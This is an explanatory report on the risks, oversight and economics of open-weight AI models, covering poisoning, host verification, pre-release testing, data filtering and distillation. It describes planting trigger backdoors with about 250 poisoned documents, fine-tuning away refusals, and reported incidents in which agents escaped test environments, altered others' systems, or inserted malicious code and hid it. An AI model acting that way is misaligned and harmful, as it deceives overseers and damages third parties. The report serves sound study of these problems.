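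Outsiders, as well as the developer, can try to plant a backdoor, because language models learn from text that anyone can put on the web. Publishing documents for this purpose is known as data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

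This result suggests that larger models are no harder to poison, at least up to 13 billion weights. Many people had assumed they would be, because they thought an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether so few documents could teach a much larger model something dangerous. A developer whose model had picked up a backdoor this way might not know it was there. An auditor with the full data could find 250 documents by searching for the trigger, but would first have to suspect what it was.

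Detection has improved, and the better methods need the weights. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a simple classifier reading a model's activations could tell almost perfectly when a backdoor they had planted was about to act. The classifier can raise an alarm once the trigger arrives, but it doesn't find the trigger in advance. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour as a trigger would. The researchers tried it on models with up to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it would if the backdoor made a model write subtly insecure code.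 Both methods caught backdoors that researchers had planted by ordinary training, but they don't address the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which an attacker designs to leave no trace.

### Whether people are using the published model

Even a perfect inspection of the published weights is useless to someone using a different model, which can easily happen to people who use a hosted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that a host may round the weights to save money, add a hidden watermark to the text, train the model further or set it up wrongly, and that customers may never hear about it.

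Their test compares the host's answers with answers from a copy of the published weights. The tester sends both the same prompts and collects several answers to each. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two answers will usually differ even if they come from the same model, so the test looks at averages. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token. If A is the average count for two answers from the published model, B for two answers from the host, and C for one answer from each, the distance between the models is

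A + B − 2C

If the host runs the published model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If A and B are both 12 and C is 9, the distance is 6. To see whether chance could explain that, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, repeatedly split them at random, and check how often a distance of 6 occurs.

In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to four of Meta's Llama models on nine companies' services, 31 combinations in all. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have. If each test had the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used in the researchers' simulations, chance would account for only one or two of the eleven. The test probably missed some cases too, since in simulations with about ten answers per prompt it typically caught an altered model 77 per cent of the time.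 Each check cost less than a dollar. Where there was a difference, a safety test of Meta's weights may not hold for the model customers were using, though the difference doesn't prove that the host was dishonest or that the answers were worse.

In 2025 Moonshot released K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other companies that host Kimi K2. It compares when the model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine, and whether it writes the call correctly. Moonshot named the hosts in its published results, and some hosts' versions made malformed calls far more often than its own. Moonshot competes with these companies for customers and used its own service as the standard, so an independent comparison with the downloaded weights would be more convincing.

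With closed models, outsiders can't make that comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of access to AI models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from those of the official models on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. But the test used the official service as its standard, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check whether that service was running the model OpenAI had evaluated before release.

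An auditor can use published weights to test whether a host has substituted another model, but only if the host offers the plain model. A developer's own chatbot adds instructions and filters that change the answers, so the test would show a difference even if the chatbot ran exactly the published weights. To rule out a substitution there, the auditor would have to inspect the company's systems.

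### Whether many eyes find the faults

Supporters of open release often borrow Linus's law from open-source software. The law, named after Linux creator Linus Torvalds, holds that if enough people look at the code, all bugs are easy to find and fix. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of open AI models, cite the law but think AI complicates it, partly because they consider the weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model.

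The law has a mixed record even for software. In 2012 a flaw later named Heartbleed entered OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. The program failed to check the length of certain requests, so anyone on the internet could read pieces of a server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. Although the faulty code was public, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon took two years to find it. Hardly anyone was reading the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

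In the second case, an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a free compression program, and gained the right to publish new versions. In early 2024 Jia Tan released two that contained a backdoor into computers running Linux. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz, and reported the backdoor in March, before it had reached most systems. Reviewers reading the public code would probably have missed it, because the attacker had put one part only in the packages that users download and had disguised the rest as test files that no human would read.

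Neither case supports the idea that publication guarantees inspection. Still, publishing has a real advantage, because it let Freund trace a suspicion to its source without asking anyone, then take the malicious code apart and see what it did. A researcher who notices something odd in an open-weight model is just as free to investigate but will usually learn less. They can measure how often the odd behaviour occurs and perhaps find activations that go with it. But they usually can't find the cause without the training data, because the weights are even less legible than the test files in xz.

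Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to ordinary software. The fix for Heartbleed was a few lines of code that any competent programmer could read. If a developer retrains a model to remove a fault, outsiders have to test the new version to find out whether the fault is gone and whether the retraining introduced another.

The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads. These models are the most likely to be examined carefully, and a fault in one of them can spread to the many products built on it.

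## Who answers for a model after its weights are published?

A company that runs a closed model can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. That August, OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If researchers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version, but the old copies would still work and OpenAI couldn't make anyone replace them.

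The developer also loses control over how people use the model. Anyone with their own copy can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models whose makers deliberately disabled safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Beyond the Binary* warns that people can also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, through small changes that seem harmless.

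Nobody has a full record of how people use an open-weight model. A company that sells access can look for patterns of abuse in its logs and close accounts, but a developer can do neither for copies on other people's machines. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which has an interest in the answer because it publishes the GLM models.

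### Tracing one harm through four parties

Suppose a chatbot on a clinic's website tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The model behind it began as an open-weight release that refused to recommend doses. A small company fine-tuned it on medical conversations to make it more helpful and put the result online. A hosting company runs the modified model, and the clinic pays for each answer.

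An investigator would probably start with the clinic, which is the user here. The patient may have a screenshot, and the clinic may have logged the conversation and its instructions to the chatbot. Without these records, the investigator can't establish what the patient asked and would have to guess at the rest.

The host should know which customer sent the request and when, because it charges for each request, but it may not have kept the text. The investigator also needs to know which version of the model was running, since hosts sometimes alter the published weights. If the host has replaced that version and kept no copy, nobody can repeat the exchange faithfully. If the clinic had run the model on its own computers, there would be no host and none of these records.

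If the modified weights are still online, the investigator can put the patient's question to both the original and the modified model and calculate how likely each is to recommend the dangerous dose, which closed models rarely allow. A large difference would point to the fine-tuning as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the company that did the fine-tuning had checked the model's safety afterwards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. The checklist covers whether anyone tested the model's safety again after changing it, and whether they compared the result with the original.

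The company may also have deleted the weights or published them under a pseudonym. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer which model a variant descends from and to mark weights so that copies stay recognisable. People can defeat both with some effort, and neither identifies the person who made the changes.

The developer can produce the original weights and test results showing that its own version refused to recommend doses. It has no record of the clinic or the conversation. Whether this clears the developer depends partly on whether it should have expected somebody to weaken the refusals by accident. Researchers reported that effect in 2023, so the developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have expected it. Evidence that it knew its own model had this weakness would be in its internal records.

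Each party holds part of the evidence, and each can plausibly blame another. The law may not settle who is responsible either. Under the EU's rules, as Tse and colleagues describe them, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The clinic's supplier could argue that a little medical fine-tuning doesn't have that effect.

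A deliberate offender leaves far less evidence. A fraudster who runs a modified model at home to write scam messages may leave only the messages themselves. A commercial service can hide a watermark in everything its model writes, but someone running their own copy can leave it out. With a closed model, the company would normally have an account and a log to search, though outsiders would depend on the company to search them.

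The sites that distribute models are one of the few places where anyone can intervene after a model's release. But Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Licence conditions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, and they are hard to enforce even when they remain. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

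### What developers test before they publish

Since a developer can do so little after release, the most useful question is usually what it did beforehand. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests were largely designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" practices, and they reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

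So most developers had not done the testing that Paskov and colleagues consider suitable for an irreversible release, though that doesn't mean the other 36 families are dangerous.

The main difference between testing an open model and testing a closed one is that the developer has to consider how other people might modify the open one. Tse and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes and alter them in other ways to see what a capable opponent could get them to do. They also recommend estimating marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

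Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tested what an attacker could do by retraining the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and who can retrain such a model but can't build one from scratch. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and found that it lost little or no ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

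The biology version improved on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and was better at searching the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. It beat o3 by one point on one of their own four biology tests and lost on the other three. The two were about equal on four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

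The hacking version hardly improved, despite training on 264 practice challenges. It scored below o3, and none of the models completed any task in a simulated computer network without hints. Most of the hacking version's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as a serious danger. Wallace and colleagues concluded that even a maliciously retrained gpt-oss was unlikely to add much to the risk, particularly because other open-weight models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. They didn't retrain those models, but the omission doesn't undermine their conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

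The study has other limitations. The training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only basic tools. A real attacker might have better data and tools. The comparison with rival models also has a weakness that perfect measurements would not fix. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added very little, and nobody is responsible for the total. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

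OpenAI had outsiders review the work, though on restrictive terms. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR counts eight.

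METR also asked what results would put a model in the High category. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. This is a serious omission, because o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. A model that scores a little below o3 might be well short of the danger level or just under it, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without the thresholds. So although outsiders can repeat much of the experiment on the published weights, they can't check the decision that OpenAI based on it.

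AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro show that the findings about hacking are also out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Testing can give a developer reason not to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model safer. Most safeguards that developers add after training are easy to remove, and some developers don't attempt tamper-resistant ones. Future of Life Institute (2025) found no such safeguards on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or Google's Gemma models. Preventing a model from learning dangerous material is more promising, because nobody can then recover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals.

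In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model had unfiltered data. For the others, software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

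The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

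O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps isn't many, because anyone able to run a hundred can probably afford thousands. They think the real obstacle may be finding good material to train on. The documents and test questions they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge cost their makers over $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers included the relevant passage with a question, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this by disrupting the model's activations when it detected the forbidden subject. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This is a considerable gap, because many models can search the web for such passages.

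It is also unclear how well filtering training data works on larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model no weaker in biology than its general ability would suggest. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because halving a dataset may leave a large model with plenty to learn from, whereas the strict filter in the earlier study removed everything it flagged.

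The method seems to work for specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, but it works poorly for general tendencies such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Hacking may be the hardest case, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Publishing later, or only behind the frontier

Some developers now publish in stages. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access first to selected security partners, then more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines, an American developer, published the full weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 but only previewed a smaller one, Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking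 Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the fact that a release can't be undone as a reason to test thoroughly and publish gradually.

While a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can see how people use it and can still withdraw it. Staged release therefore gives the developer some evidence about use that it would otherwise never have. It may also suit the developer commercially. But people who intend to misuse a model have good reason to wait for the weights, so a few months with little misuse on a monitored service is only weak evidence of safety. Publishing the weights in the last stage is also as irreversible as publishing them immediately.

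Another proposal is to publish only models that are clearly weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI followed this pattern with gpt-oss, which it released two days before the stronger GPT-5. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for testing, with the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpasses the closed frontier, and a simplified evaluation for one well below it.

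The case for keeping open-weight models behind the frontier is that society has had time to prepare for what they can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. If open-weight models reach that level some months later, Firefox's maintainers will have had those months to fix the vulnerabilities. The current gap is three to seven months, which isn't long, especially for organisations that are slow to install updates.

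A rule like this also depends on every capable developer following it. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that at about the same time, DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so the comparison is loose, but one company's caution doesn't bind another. *Beyond the Binary* therefore calls for common standards under which developers could publish more capable models only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. R Street uses the same fact to ask whether restricting one provider controls an ability at all or just determines who can get it easily.

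AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes deliberately keeping open models less capable than the best closed ones. It concedes that a published model may be impossible to withdraw if dangers emerge later. But it argues that governments should restrict models only on strong evidence of risks that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also argues that developers' safeguards are only one line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Keeping open models permanently behind would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism".

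The argument about dependence is strong and gets stronger as more work relies on these models. The argument about evidence has aged less well. In August 2025, the essay could claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year of progress in hacking has made that much harder to defend. The essay also assumes that there will be time to respond once good evidence arrives, but that evidence may arrive after a model's weights have been published, when it is too late to withhold them.

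The essay's less controversial fallback position is that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with public testing bodies and document their decision. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, starts from the opposing side but reaches a similar position, and objects that the American government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

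Reviewers can test a model with its safeguards already removed, as Wallace and colleagues did. This answers the usual objection that such a review is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards that were tested. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too. MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail the review, enforced through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. That would inconvenience users of the biggest models far more than users of models that run on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that the ban wouldn't reach computers abroad, and so calls for cooperation with China.

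### Closed models also get out of control

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that a company controls its model. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests in the summer of 2026, MacCarthy describes a case reported by Britain's AISI in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then tried to hide what it had done when someone noticed. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, reached the internet during a security test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. According to security researchers, the open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

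These incidents happened on computers that the developers or their contractors controlled, so publishing the weights would not have caused or prevented them. But they weaken the assumption that closed models are supervised. A company can have complete logs and still fail to act on them in time, and the public usually learns what happened only when the company chooses to disclose it. Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident on 5 August, almost four weeks after it put the model on sale.

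A closed developer can still act once it learns of a problem with its model. Meta could have suspended Muse Spark 1.1 or changed it for every customer on the day it learned of the break-in. In August it was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If that model had a similar fault, Meta could after that correct only the copies on its own servers.

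## What does a developer give up by publishing a model?

How much a developer gives up by publishing depends on what it publishes, because a rival would pay a great deal for some parts of an AI product and almost nothing for others.

### What each part is worth to a rival

| Part | What a rival gains | How else the rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A proven design that it would still have to train | Research papers, hiring, its own experiments |
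| Training methods | Cheaper or better training for its own later models | Papers for some methods, hiring for many of the rest |
| Training data | Material for its own later models | Crawling the web for the public part; buying or making the rest, or extracting it from another model |
| Weights | The finished product, ready to sell | Training an equal model, imitating this one from its answers, or theft |
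| Safety records | Some test methods and warnings about failures | Its own tests, incident reports, court documents |

A developer gives up the least by publishing the architecture. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Anyone could then use it, but competitors still had to collect data, pay for computing and get the training to work. Developers often publish improvements too. Moonshot described one of Kimi K3's main design features in a technical report four months before it released the model.

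Training methods are worth more than a model's finished weights, because they can lower the cost of every later model. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, achieves with 20 trillion tokens of data what would otherwise take 40 trillion, halving the cost of reaching a given level of performance, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). If that is right, a rival that learned the method could save a lot of money on a large model, but it couldn't learn the method from the finished weights.

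Most of the value of training data to a rival lies in material that someone had to make specially, such as expert answers, practice tasks and worked examples of reasoning. Even a small collection can be expensive to make, as the biology material for the *Deep Ignorance* experiments was.

The records that an audit of the company most needs are its safety records, which are among those a competitor would value least. They would do little to help a competitor build a better model, although they might reveal what an unreleased one can do. The main risk of disclosing them is that an attacker could exploit a weakness the developer hasn't fixed, or that somebody suing the company could use a message showing that managers knew about a danger.

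A developer gives up more by publishing a model's weights than by publishing its architecture. A competitor who has only the architecture still has to train the model, which is the expensive part. The weights are the result of that training, so a company that downloads them can sell the model without knowing how to train one, as long as it has enough computing power to run it. People sometimes argue that AI companies can publish their models because they have published their designs for years without ruining themselves, but that record only supports publishing architecture.

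### Who profits from an invention

In an influential 1986 paper, David Teece proposed an explanation for why companies so often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, begins with EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth year, while later entrants continued to make money.

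In Teece's account, the outcome depends largely on how easily others can copy the invention, which both technology and law affect. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is relatively easy to protect, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems, is almost impossible to protect. Copying is also harder when the knowledge is tacit, meaning it isn't written down and people have to learn it from those who already have it.

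The outcome also depends on who owns the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to profit from the invention, such as factories, marketing and after-sales service. Some of these are generic, like most of the equipment needed to make running shoes. Others are specialised, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary engine. When an invention is easy to copy and the industry has settled on a standard design, competition shifts to price, and owning specialised assets becomes critical.

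A closed model is fairly well protected in this sense. Its customers are in much the same position as the firms in one of Teece's examples, which license a petrochemical company's process and get the catalyst from that company. Even a licensee that breaks its contract and analyses the catalyst can't work out how to make it, and the supplier can cut off deliveries.

Publishing the weights removes that protection more thoroughly than handing over a catalyst would, because anyone can copy a file without knowing how it was made. Much of a developer's skill in training models is tacit, but the weights are a list of numbers produced with that skill, and a competitor can use them without learning it.

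In Teece's framework, a developer's profit after publishing a model depends on its complementary assets. Data centres are largely generic, since a competitor can rent the same chips. An existing customer base, or a popular product that the model improves, is much harder to reproduce. Mark Zuckerberg could therefore be right that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, even though the same decision could ruin a company that depends on selling access to its model.

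A licence can restore some legal protection. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A developer could go further and let people download a model for testing while forbidding them to sell access to it. Commercial hosts advertise, so the licence would be easier to enforce against them than against an anonymous person who strips out a model's refusals, at least in countries whose courts would uphold it. Such a release would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude fields of activity.

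### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and assumes a fixed volume of sales. A developer spends $600 million training a model it will sell for one year. Running the model costs $1 per million tokens, and customers buy 300 trillion tokens at $4 per million. The developer makes $3 on each million tokens, for a total margin of $900 million. After paying for the training, it has $300 million left.

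Now suppose the developer publishes the weights on the first day. Other companies, which have no training costs to recover, host the same model and charge $1.20. The developer has to match that price, so it makes only 20 cents on each million tokens, or $60 million over the year, a tenth of what it spent on training.

The developer could also sell the model privately for some months before publishing it. It earns $75 million in each month before publication and $5 million in each month after. If it publishes after *m* months, its margin for the year, in millions of dollars, is

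75m + 5(12 − m) = 60 + 70m

| Weights published | Margin for the year | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $900 million | $300 million |
| After nine months | $690 million | $90 million |
| After three months | $270 million | −$330 million |
| On the first day | $60 million | −$540 million |

Each month of delay is worth $70 million, and the developer recovers its training costs if it waits a little under eight months.

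Customers would probably buy more at the lower price. But at 20 cents per million tokens, the developer would have to sell ten times as much just to cover its training costs, while competing for those sales with every other host.

The example may exaggerate how quickly the price would fall. In a survey of developers, Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and it attributes this more to the tools for running open models than to the models' abilities. Some customers might therefore keep paying more for the original service. A developer that runs its model more efficiently than other hosts would also keep more of its margin. If its cost were 60 cents instead of $1, it would make $180 million a year at the price of $1.20. Efficient data centres would then be a complementary asset in Teece's sense.

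The example leaves out what competitors can build with the weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling. A developer that publishes its model may lose sales of its next model to products like these.

### When rivals already have something similar

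A developer gives up less by publishing if a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good. Suppose, in the same example, that the competitor charges $1.50 and the developer has to match that price. Keeping the weights secret then earns the developer a margin of only $150 million, so publishing them costs it $90 million instead of $840 million. If the competing model is open-weight and hosts already sell it for $1.20, publishing costs the developer nothing by this measure.

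The developer doesn't recover its $600 million whether or not it publishes. Publishing costs it little because competition has already taken most of its margin. The developer with the best model has the most to lose by publishing, and its model is the one outsiders most want to check.

Models that look nearly equal can still be worth different amounts to customers. In September, Mozilla put Kimi K3 two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on a combined index, at 30 per cent of the price. But Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points on a test of professional work graded by experts, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. A customer who cares about such work has a reason to pay Anthropic's higher price. If Anthropic published the weights, that reason would disappear, because every host could offer the same model.

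Competition also limits what a developer can gain by delaying. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so a developer that needs almost eight months of high prices may not get them. If an equally good open model is released after five months and hosts sell it for $1.20, the developer in the example makes $410 million over the year whether or not it then publishes its own model.

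That suggests a compromise in which a developer publishes each model once open competitors have caught up with it. The developer would lose little beyond any help the weights gave competitors with later models. But outsiders would get the weights only after the public had used the model for months, perhaps when its successor was already on sale. Publication would therefore help researchers who study how models work more than it would help anyone deciding whether to trust the developer's current model.

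### Copying a model through its answers

One counterargument is that competitors can copy a closed model's abilities anyway through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with a closed model if it can get enough answers from the service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

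The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. These counts don't measure how much the companies copied. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Alibaba also used Claude for general research and engineering.

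The companies have said little about the accounts. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In June, Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

In July, Moonshot's Huang denied speculation that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of other models and credited its performance to original design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3 and joked that building a frontier model so quickly would be a world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

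Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly by copying Fable. It doesn't answer Anthropic's later, broader accusation, which concerns the older Opus models and activity that began in May. A company also wouldn't need to start from scratch to use distilled material, since it can add it late in a model's training.

The Chinese government has defended the companies. Its first direct response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denied that they had distilled American models but also called distillation widespread in both countries. When three US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, the ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the agencies had published no evidence. Shen (2026),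 in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers outside China's government had made a similar complaint about the claims against K3.

Anthropic describes its evidence, which includes network addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence because it is in Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and cites the copying to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The detail makes the accusations more credible, but they are still one company's account of its competitors.

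### How much of the gap distillation closes

Early attempts at distillation had disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models imitated ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that those answers didn't cover well.

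Later results were much better for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning from DeepSeek's large R1 model. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A much smaller model trained on the examples scored 72.6, while one trained from the same base model by trial and error scored 47. Distillation therefore closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the trial-and-error model and R1. However, DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, and answers to mathematics problems are easy to check.

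A closed model is harder for a competitor to copy. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes the copied text less useful for training. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but it gives no figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't show how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI overall. 李 reported that Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. His objection to K3 was that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier ones.

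Closed models can be partly copied through distillation, but publishing a model gives away more. Someone who distils a closed model has to collect its answers, pay for more training and accept an imperfect copy. The developer can meanwhile block accounts and change what the service reveals. Someone who downloads the weights has the whole model at once. They can also distil it more easily, because they can generate as many answers as their computers allow and record the exact word probabilities.

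Distillation shortens how long a closed developer can charge high prices. In the worked example, if distillation brought an equally good model to market at $1.20 after eight months instead of ten, the developer would lose $140 million. But the developer would also give up less by publishing in the eighth month, because the price would be about to fall anyway.

### Lawsuits over training data

Disclosing training data can also lead to lawsuits. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. That July the authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement and used the list as evidence that the company had copied their work.

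Meta won the main argument in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their work. Chhabria stressed that the decision covered only the 13 authors then in the case and didn't make Meta's conduct lawful in general. The decision also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

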